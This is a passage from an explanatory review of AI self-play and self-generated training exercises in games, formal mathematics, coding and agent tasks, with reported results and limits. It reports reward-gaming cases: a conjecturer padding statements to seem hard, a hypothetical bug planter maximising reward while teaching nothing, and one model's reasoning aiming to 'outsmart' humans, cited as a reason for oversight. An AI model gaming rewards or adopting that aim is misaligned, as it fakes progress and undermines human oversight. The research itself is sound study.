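| XLand and AdA | Tiles, objects and types of rule chosen by people | Exact checks by the simulator |
| OMNI-EPIC | One physics simulator and what the language model can write | Code from the language model |
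| SIMA 2 with Genie 3 | What Genie 3 can generate and Gemini can suggest | Gemini's judgement |

The systems with the widest range of worlds have the least reliable scores. XLand could check exactly whether each goal was met because people had built its goals from statements that a computer can check. When a language model can propose almost any task, the system needs a scoring method that works for almost any task, and so far that has usually been code written by a language model or the model's own assessment. Language models that write exercises for themselves face the same problem.

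OMNI-EPIC comes closest to removing the limits on which worlds a learner can invent. It currently works within one physics simulator, but Faldor and colleagues suggest letting it modify existing simulators or write new ones. It would still depend on human text to determine which worlds are worth building. Hughes and colleagues see this as an advantage because it directs the search towards discoveries that people can use.

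Faldor and colleagues found that, by their own measure, OMNI-EPIC kept producing new, interesting and learnable tasks for as long as their budget allowed. However, a language model judged which tasks were interesting, and the runs were short. A stronger test would train one agent on all the tasks for much longer and periodically check whether it was improving on problems that neither the agent nor the language model had chosen.

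## How close does formal mathematics come to the board-game case?

Among systems that generate their own worlds, those with the most varied tasks had the least reliable scores. Formal mathematics largely avoids this trade-off because the supply of statements to try to prove is endless and a computer can check any proof exactly. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lists formal checks, game rules and running code among the ways of judging success that have suited self-play best.

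Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave gaps that a trained reader can fill. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved.

Lean displays a statement to be proved, such as "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", as a goal. The user types a command called a tactic, which moves "P and Q are both true" into a list of assumptions and leaves "Q and P are both true" as the new goal. Another tactic uses the assumption to finish that goal, and the kernel then checks the whole proof. Harder proofs work the same way but take many more tactics, and they usually draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean.

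This is a lot like a game, but it has only some of the properties that made human data unnecessary in Go:

| Property | In formal proof |
|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Yes. Lean works out exactly what each tactic leaves to prove. |
| Automatic score | Yes, for proofs. The kernel accepts or rejects each one. |
| Two-player zero-sum play | No. A prover has no opponent. |
| Cheap games | Partly. Checking one proof is cheap, but a hard statement can take a huge number of attempts. |
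| Results from random play | Rarely. Almost every attempt at a hard statement fails. |

Without an opponent, nothing keeps the difficulty at the right level. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) explains why making two provers compete to solve more problems from a fixed list would stall. Suppose the list has 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once both provers can prove the 100 theorems but neither has any chance of proving the conjecture, every contest is a draw and they stop learning. The paper therefore proposes treating the invention of conjectures and the search for proofs as one problem.

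Mathematics also has no starting position like Go's empty board, from which play can reach every other position, so a person or a program has to supply the statements to prove.

### AlphaProof: a million human problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got most of its statements from people. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. A neural network takes in the current goals and assumptions, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the suggestions in Lean.

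AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's when a tactic splits a goal into parts. A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof has to cover every part, so the search focuses on the part that looks hardest. If one part needs three more steps and the other seven, the position's value is −7.

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, so it didn't start from random play. For the main stage of reinforcement learning, a version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start this process.

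On a test of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, the translator got 60% right on the first try. A wrong translation is still a usable exercise, because AlphaProof tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, and Lean can check a proof of either kind.

AlphaProof spent more time on statements it hadn't tried or could solve only some of the time, and less on those it had mastered or kept failing to solve. It could adjust the difficulty only by choosing from a stock of statements translated from human problems. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main training, whereas in Go supplying the problems took no extra computation.

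### Practising on variants of one hard problem

AlphaProof generates new problems when it can't solve one it has been given. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It works from 791 examples of problems paired with variants, and promising variants become starting points for more. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants of a single target. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them and the target until it solves the target or runs out of time.

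Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
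| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved about 15 percentage points more problems than the longest search, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computation. A search with the same budget might have closed some of the gap. Still, raising the search budget 360-fold had added only 10 to 12 points, so training on variants probably produced some gains that more searching would not have.

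At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

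### STP: conjectures that are barely provable

AlphaProof's variants came from a fixed model, which didn't learn to write better ones. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one language model to both write and prove conjectures. The model receives a theorem it has already proved and writes a related conjecture. It then makes 32 attempts to prove the conjecture, and Lean checks each one.

The model learns to write more conjectures like those that pass three tests:

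1. At least one attempt succeeds, but no more than a quarter do. With 32 attempts, that means between one and eight.
2. The proof uses a particular earlier result that the model received with the theorem, which keeps the conjecture related to it.
3. The conjecture isn't among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to their own length. A long statement with a short proof is probably just padded.

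The method also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the problems the model hasn't solved yet. Otherwise the model could settle on one topic.

In one example, the model started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 and generated the conjecture that (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + x^n for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new statement is more general and a little harder to prove, but similar methods work for both.

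Dong and Ma used LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, as their main source of problems. STP proved 28.5% of them, compared with a previous best of 13.2% by a different system. It also did much better than ordinary training from the same starting model. Many of the statements are faulty and can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved ones by hand, found 13 impossible to prove, and estimated from this that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the whole collection is provable.

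The conjectures helped mainly by giving the model statements it could prove. At one point in a related experiment with Isabelle, another formal language, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the unsolved problems were correct, or about one in 19,000, while the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. STP therefore supplied one of the missing properties, early results to learn from. It still needed human problems for ideas and to show which topics mattered.

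### Minimo: starting from axioms alone

Minimo comes closer to AlphaGo Zero's starting point. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started it with only a network with random weights and the axioms of a small field. They tried three fields: propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not"; the arithmetic of whole numbers; and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone.

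An untrained network would write gibberish, so Minimo restricts it at each step to symbols that can still form a proper statement. Minimo proves only 10–20% of its early conjectures, because the rest are false or too hard. It also learns from failed attempts. For instance, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats that result as if it had been the goal, which gives it a true statement and a proof to learn from. Without this trick, the conjectures it could prove soon became too easy.

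Minimo improved in all three fields over five rounds of 200 conjectures each. Its longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving theorems that were not in its training data, taken from a logic textbook and a teaching game. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers, which requires induction.

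So a system can start learning mathematics without human proofs or problems, but Minimo remained at a very elementary level. It never added its results to a library, so it had to build every proof from the axioms. Such proofs may be exponentially longer than proofs that use earlier theorems, and they soon become too long for a search to find.

Its conjectures became harder mostly by getting longer. An early one in group theory was e = e, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Multiplying by e changes nothing, so this is little more than a complicated way of writing the assumption.

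### The same method for programs

Formal checking also works for software. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write programs together with proofs that each program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, rather than the few that ordinary tests try.

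A proposer writes specifications, a solver attempts each one ten times, and a verifier checks the results. The proposer sees earlier specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, depending on how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at each level. The first specifications come from human-written problems, but the solver trains only on its own verified solutions.

On the main set of 274 problems, the solver succeeded on a single try 65.6% of the time, compared with 34.5% after the same training without new problems. The largest gain was 9.6-fold on another set, from 3.8% to 36.8%, though the multiple is so large partly because ordinary training did badly there.

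In tests by Wilf and colleagues, reliable checking mattered much more than precise control of the curriculum. When the solver trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, its success rate on the main set fell from 65.6% to 31.8%, and it roughly halved on two other sets. Removing the difficulty labels caused an average drop of just 5.6%, perhaps because the proposer could only partly control the difficulty. The solver passed 55% of attempts on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

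### What the checker can't tell

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof that it does. Running the program on one non-empty list would expose the mistake.

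Such errors are common in translated mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 problems from a collection that a model had translated into Lean. After they removed those that another model judged unprovable because of a translation error, 3,323 were left. Other errors make a problem trivial. Hubert and colleagues found problems with contradictory assumptions in a standard test set, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

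The kernel also doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. Winning is the real aim in Go, but "barely provable" is only a proxy for "worth learning from". One of STP's conjectures was that x^n − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but oddly weak. Dong and Ma suggest that such a statement might still be a useful exercise, because it could teach the model to connect two areas of mathematics.

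Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show how far apart the two aims can be. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if any prover of a given kind would find them about equally hard. A conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to linked ones, and the prover trains on what it finds. Suppose that every finite set A of theorems satisfies

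κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

where deg(A) adds up the links of all the theorems in A, |∂A| counts the links that lead out of A, and κ is a fixed number. If κ is 10, for instance, the outward links always make up at least a tenth of the total. Under this and some further assumptions about how well the prover learns, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

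But the new theorems could all be longer and longer sums, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few links of those the prover knows. This measure favours knowledge spread over many areas. Their condition is hard to check for real mathematics, and even exponential growth would not guarantee that a system discovers anything interesting.

### Measuring the drift into artificial problems

Bailey and colleagues measured the effect of training a conjecturer for a long time with a reward based only on difficulty. Their conjecturer received an unsolved problem and wrote a simpler, related one, and it earned more reward for problems the solver rarely solved.

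About 4 million attempts into training, the conjecturer began to write bloated statements. Conclusions of the form "A or B or C" appeared in less than 10% of the original problems but eventually in more than 80% of the conjectures, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, so extra parts can make a problem harder to work through without adding new mathematics.

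These conjectures gave the solver more material to train on, but it solved fewer of the original problems. To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a language model that scores each conjecture for simplicity and relevance to the unsolved problem. With the guide, conjectures stayed about as short as the original problems. The solver was projected to eventually solve 67.1% of problems with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that such projections can be off by about one point. Both versions did much better than training without conjectures.

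Giving the conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. Without them, and without the guide, it wrote plenty of difficult problems that didn't help. A fixed conjecturer, as in AlphaProof, helped, but less than one that kept learning, because the solver soon learned to solve every problem the fixed one could write.

The guide reintroduces human judgement, because its model learned from human text and the researchers wrote its instructions after repeatedly reading the conjectures and noting their flaws. *CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a measure that relies less on human judgement. It rewards a conjecture if training on it would change the solver in much the same way as training on a verified proof of a related problem. This measure still requires a set of target problems to determine which changes are useful.

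### How much of AI's progress in mathematics came from self-made problems?

By late 2026, AI systems had advanced well beyond competition problems to solving open problems in research mathematics. These successes don't show whether the systems generated their own training problems, because a prover can also improve through more human problems, a larger model or a longer search. Bailey and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the leading formal provers relied on complex strategies and agent systems while solving problems, which is a different source of progress from a self-made curriculum.

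According to its developers, AlphaProof got its general skill from human-written problems translated into formal language. Self-generated variants helped with the hardest problems, including the three it solved at the 2024 IMO, but people had chosen the problems on which those variants were based.

The systems that depend most on their own conjectures are much smaller research projects. Bailey and colleagues' solver has 7 billion parameters, and its target problems range from school to undergraduate level. Practising on its own conjectures, it eventually solved more of the target problems than a model almost 100 times larger did in four attempts at each. This is good evidence that self-made problems can help a prover solve more of the problems people have set, but it doesn't show that self-made problems drove the advances in research mathematics.

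Research also involves deciding what to study and inventing new concepts. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that wrote and proved its own conjectures and rediscovered a research-level theorem. Its developers called the highlighted conjectures "relatively natural", however, and wanted deeper ones. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open question and note that AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of known concepts.

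## Can a language model set itself exercises and learn from them?

Proof-checked loops such as STP work only on statements in a formal language. Running code is a more flexible check, because a computer can run almost any program a language model writes and record its exact output. But it is weaker than a proof, since each run tests only one input.

The clearest example is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Absolute Zero*. This single language model writes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, without training on any puzzles written by people.

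### How Absolute Zero works

Each puzzle has a program, an input and the output the program gives for it. The solver sees some of these and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 10. It can become three types of puzzle:

1. Predict the output. The solver sees the program and the input 3, and should answer 10.
2. Infer an input. The solver sees the program and the output 10, and has to find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct, because the computer runs the program on the solver's answer and compares the outputs.
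3. Write the program. The solver sees a short description and a few examples, such as 0 → 1, 1 → 2 and 2 → 5. The computer tests its program on further examples, such as 3 → 10 and 5 → 26, so a program that just lists the visible answers will fail.

For the first two types, the proposer receives six earlier puzzles and writes a different program with an input. The system then runs the program twice in Python and rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, gives two different results or uses a banned module, such as the one for random numbers. For the third type, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python computes the outputs for all three types, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answers to its own puzzles.

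The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of eight attempts that the solver gets right:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, the proposer earns 0.75. If it gets all 8 right or all 8 wrong, the proposer earns nothing. The highest possible reward is 0.875, for 1 right answer in 8, but aiming for it is risky because a solver with a one-in-eight chance of solving a puzzle will fail all 8 attempts about a third of the time. On average, the proposer earns most from puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

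The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, -0.5 for a wrong one, and -1 for an answer in the wrong format. Training adjusts the same weights for both roles. The researchers gave the system one puzzle to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, and report that the model could have started without it.

Python provides an exact simulator and an automatic score, two of the properties that made Go suitable for self-play, and checking each puzzle takes little compute. Unlike Go, the game between proposer and solver isn't zero-sum, because both do badly when a puzzle is impossible.

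### Absolute Zero's results

Zhao and colleagues started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One was the general version, and the other, called Coder, had extra training on code. They tested the results on three sets of coding problems and six of mathematics. For comparison, the table includes two models that other researchers had trained from the same starting points on human-made problems:

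| Model | Human-made problems | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version, before training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder version, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero's average of 50.4 was the highest of any model in the comparison, 1.8 points above the next best. Whether it beat training on human-made problems depended on the starting model. Human-made problems worked better for the general version. Absolute Zero scored much higher than AceCoder when both started from Coder, but most of that gap was in mathematics, and AceCoder had practised only on coding problems. Some models trained on mathematics problems scored up to 45.8 in that subject, compared with Absolute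 Zero's 39.1.

For models of this size, puzzles they set themselves seem roughly as useful as tens of thousands of human-made problems. The comparison is rough because some of the tests are small. Two are competition papers with 30 problems each, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points.

It's surprising that programming puzzles helped so much with mathematics. The two Absolute Zero models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on human-made coding problems gained only 0.65 on average. But several models in that second group started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve.

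Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using the general version, to see what each contributed:

| Version of the system | Average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer gets no training of its own | 45.4 |
| Proposer sees no earlier puzzles | 43.8 |
| No "write the program" puzzles | 43.8 |
| Only "predict the output" puzzles | 43.3 |

Variety mattered more than rewarding the proposer. The system gained 7 points with a reward for good puzzles and 5.6 without one. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a different reward, highest when the solver succeeded half the time, and final accuracy fell by 2%. Wilf and colleagues had similarly found that controlling difficulty precisely added little when they trained a model to write verified programs.

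### SPIRAL: learning to reason from simple games

A language model can also practise on games, as AlphaZero did, in the hope that what it learns will help with other problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the rules decide who wins.

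The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning from that side says less about how well the model played. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and training on

A = R − b

where R is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the first player's average is 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

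The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. They also trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores:

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
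| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, and it also beat training against a fixed opponent. When the learner trained against one of Google's Gemini models, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning stopped improving once it found ways to exploit that opponent. When it trained against recent versions of itself, its win rate stayed between 50% and 53%, so the games remained evenly matched, as they do in self-play at Go.

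Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that the games teach reasoning habits that carry over to mathematics. They used another language model to look for these habits and found that, late in training, the learner worked through cases one by one in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

But Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model to 43.4, nearly as high as all three games together did. A game with three cards can't contain much mathematics, so self-play probably made the model more often use reasoning it had already learned in pretraining. This would also explain why the last two models in the table gained so little. Both had been trained further after pretraining, and may already have been using most of the reasoning they had learned.

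### What "zero data" leaves out

The full title of *Absolute Zero* ends in "with Zero Data". According to an early version of its abstract, the model learns "without relying on any external data". The NeurIPS conference version narrows this to "any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on a stronger model's answers.

Even the narrower phrase describes only the last stage of training. The Qwen models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, while AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. A language model with random weights would write gibberish, and almost none of it would run as Python code. Absolute Zero therefore depends on pretraining for its first successes, whereas in Go random play is enough to produce them.

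The proposer also learns from pretraining what people write programs to do. Its puzzles included finding the area of a triangle from its sides, for example. The researchers chose the three types of puzzle, wrote the instructions for both roles and drew up the list of banned modules.

How much the training helped depended heavily on the starting model. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. In mathematics, the 14-billion model rose from 20.2 to 43.0, overtaking the 7-billion one, which rose from 23.9 to 39.1. As a larger model from the same family, the 14-billion model probably knew at least as much to begin with, so its lower starting score suggests that training on the puzzles brought out ability the first test hadn't measured.

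Qwen's developers had improved the general version with about a million examples and 150,000 further problems, and their model averages 46.7. Absolute Zero's version averages 46.8. The nearly identical scores could be a coincidence, given how different the training was, but they would also be expected if both kinds of training mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-made mathematics problems. Its reasoning in one case included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One sentence from a weak model is little evidence of anything, but Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason to keep such training loops under human oversight.

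### Does the training add ability?

Researchers try to answer this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes right answers more likely, pass@1 should rise a lot and pass@256 hardly at all.

For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate (its expected pass@1) to 50%, its expected pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. A problem that the model can solve within 256 attempts only after training is better evidence of new ability.

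Chae and colleagues ran this test on Absolute Zero's models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, while the original models did slightly better when allowed many. The advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the training seems to have neither added nor removed much ability.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in training on human-made mathematics problems. On average over five models, ordinary training changed pass@256 by −0.5 points. They trace this to the way such training usually scores a group of attempts at the same problem:

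A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r(i) is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and A(i) determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and each of the others has an A of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every A is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it can't yet solve.

To address this, Cai and colleagues showed each model a teacher's worked solutions before each round of ordinary training. The solutions covered about 20 problems at a time, chosen from those the model could rarely or never solve. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. This suggests that the models had lacked outside knowledge, which self-set puzzles don't provide.

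Chae and colleagues argue that Absolute Zero can't reach solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this limit is weak, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. But a solution that would turn up once in a billion attempts is just as unreachable in practice.

AlphaGo Zero also learned only from its own play, but its small improvements added up to superhuman strength, and a language model might do the same with enough training. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Absolute Zero's runs lasted only 500 steps, so they can't rule out similar gains from longer training.

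### Planting bugs in real code

Another way past the limits of pretraining is to give the model new material to practise on. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a person with nothing but a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have worked out over the years about building real software. The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore had their model practise in existing software projects.

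One model again plays both roles. The first role is to plant a bug:

1. The model explores a project and finds out how to run its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works.
2. It breaks the code, for example by deleting part of it or undoing an old improvement.
3. It removes or weakens some tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.

The system checks that the chosen tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail after it, and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. It also restores the changed files one at a time, and rejects the bug unless restoring each file makes at least one failing test pass.

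In the second role, the model has to repair the damage. It sees the broken project and the tests that the bug planter removed. For example, if the bug planter deleted the code that makes delivery free on large orders, along with its test, the repairer sees that test and has to write code that passes it. The system restores the original tests before judging the repair, so the repairer can't succeed by changing them. It also deletes the project's history so that the repairer can't look up the old code.

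The repairer earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug planter's reward is

r = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1

where s is the share of repairs that succeed. If 1 repair in 8 succeeds, it earns 0.775, and if 4 do, it earns 0.1. It gets −0.8 if all or none succeed, and −1 if the bug fails the checks. Failed repairs also become new exercises, because they often contain the sort of mistakes that programmers make by accident.

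Wei and colleagues started with a version of the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. People had described these problems in ordinary language, and the model had not practised on such descriptions in self-play. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy that practised on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same projects.

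This is stronger evidence for self-set exercises than Absolute Zero's results, because both copies had the same starting model, projects and training settings. Individual scores are uncertain by about two points. The model's exercises replaced human-made ones, but people still wrote the code in every project and the tests used to check repairs, since the bug planter has to choose from tests that the project already contains.

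The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered:

- Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at solving real problems.
- Training only on repairing a fixed stock of bugs from earlier runs helped less than doing both.
- When the instructions simply asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, which taught the repairer little. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and adding reversals of old changes worked best.
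- Rewarding the bug planter for suitable difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding any valid bug.

The last result agrees with what happened when Absolute Zero's proposer got no training. The share of successful repairs is a single noisy number, and the bug planter can learn very little from it about writing better exercises.

Wei and colleagues point out a more basic difference from Go: a perfect bug planter could earn the maximum reward while teaching the repairer nothing. It could add code that fails at random most of the time, then scramble the whole project so that nobody could find the fault. Similarly, a model setting another kind of exercise could set only longer and longer multiplications. These strategies are theoretical. To prevent them, the researchers recommend tying the exercises to varied real projects and keeping the bug planter close to its original instructions,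 whereas AlphaGo Zero never needed to limit how well its opponent played.

### Longer tasks

Many useful tasks, such as moving information between several apps, take dozens of steps in an environment that changes along the way. A proposer can't tell at the start which goals are possible. It might ask the solver to put an apple in the fridge when there is no apple in the house. Long tasks also produce many groups of attempts that all fail. A solver that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about two-thirds of the time.

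Explorer-Zero, which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, deals with both problems by having the proposer do each task first. The proposer explores, announces a task, carries it out and saves the final state of the world as the target. It can also save checkpoints, such as having found the apple and washed it. The solver starts from the same point and receives only the task description. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the share of checkpoints it reached. An attempt that reaches two of three checkpoints earns 0.67, so the model can still learn from failed attempts which approach was better.

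The proposer's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's success rate. The reward is 1 if the solver succeeds half the time and 0.5 if it succeeds a quarter of the time. The proposer also earns small bonuses for checkpoints and for using different kinds of action.

The researchers tested Explorer-Zero on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a set of simulated apps (AppWorld). They used a model with 4 billion parameters for the first two and one with 30 billion for the third. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

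| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Best earlier self-play method tested | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-made tasks still worked better than Explorer-Zero alone, though only slightly in AppWorld, whose developers reported spending five months generating its data. Models that used both did best, perhaps partly because they trained for 200 extra steps.

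Doing the task first and saving checkpoints both helped. In ScienceWorld, when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them, the trained solver completed 4.8% of the test tasks, fewer than the untrained model. That version had no demonstrated result to check against, so it treated the most common outcome among the solver's attempts as correct. The solver completed 24.7% when the proposer carried out its tasks, and 42.9% when checkpoints were added. In AppWorld, checkpoints helped mostly on the most complicated tasks.

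Explorer-Zero's proposer can set only tasks it has done itself, whereas Absolute Zero's can set problems it can't solve, because Python computes the answer. Explorer-Zero's saved state also shows only what the proposer did, so if the proposer's description of the task doesn't match that state, the solver may follow the description correctly and still fail. Explorer-Zero rejects descriptions that mention objects or apps the proposer never encountered, but it has no general way to check that a description matches the saved state.

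## Why do self-set exercises stop helping?

When a language model repeatedly sets itself exercises, it usually improves most in the early rounds. After two or three rounds, its scores level off (a plateau) or fall, sometimes below where they started (a collapse). *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models of two sizes to answer questions by searching for information. The second round raised their average scores by 4.9% and 1.6%, and later rounds added little or nothing. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* for two mathematics models that repeatedly trained on their own answers. The larger model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further training helped little or did harm.

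Some loops last longer, such as *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images as well as text and was still producing gains in its fifth round. But early stalling is common, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### R-Zero, round by round

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tracked both a model's scores and the quality of its training material, which makes their system a good case to study. R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. No program checks the answers. The most common answer simply counts as the right one, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is

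r = 1 − 2 · |p − 1/2| − c

where c is the share of questions in the same batch that closely resemble this one. If the result is negative, the reward is zero. The Challenger therefore earns most for varied questions on which half of the Solver's answers agree. Each round it writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

Suppose the Solver answers 48 four times, 56 three times, and gives three other answers once each. Then p is 0.4, the Challenger's reward is 0.8 minus the repetition penalty, and the question enters training with 48 as its answer. If the correct answer is 56, training will reward the Solver for incorrectly answering 48.

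This happened more and more often. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The last two columns come from a version in which a single model played both roles:

| Round | Maths score | Labels that were correct | Maths score, one model | Labels that were correct, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
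| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of R-Zero's improvement came in the first round, and by the third round more than half of its labels were wrong when compared with answers from Google's Gemini. In a separate check of 200 questions per round, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy was 79%, 69% and 63% in the first three rounds. Accuracy fell in both checks, although the levels differed considerably.

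### Do the exercises become too easy or too hard?

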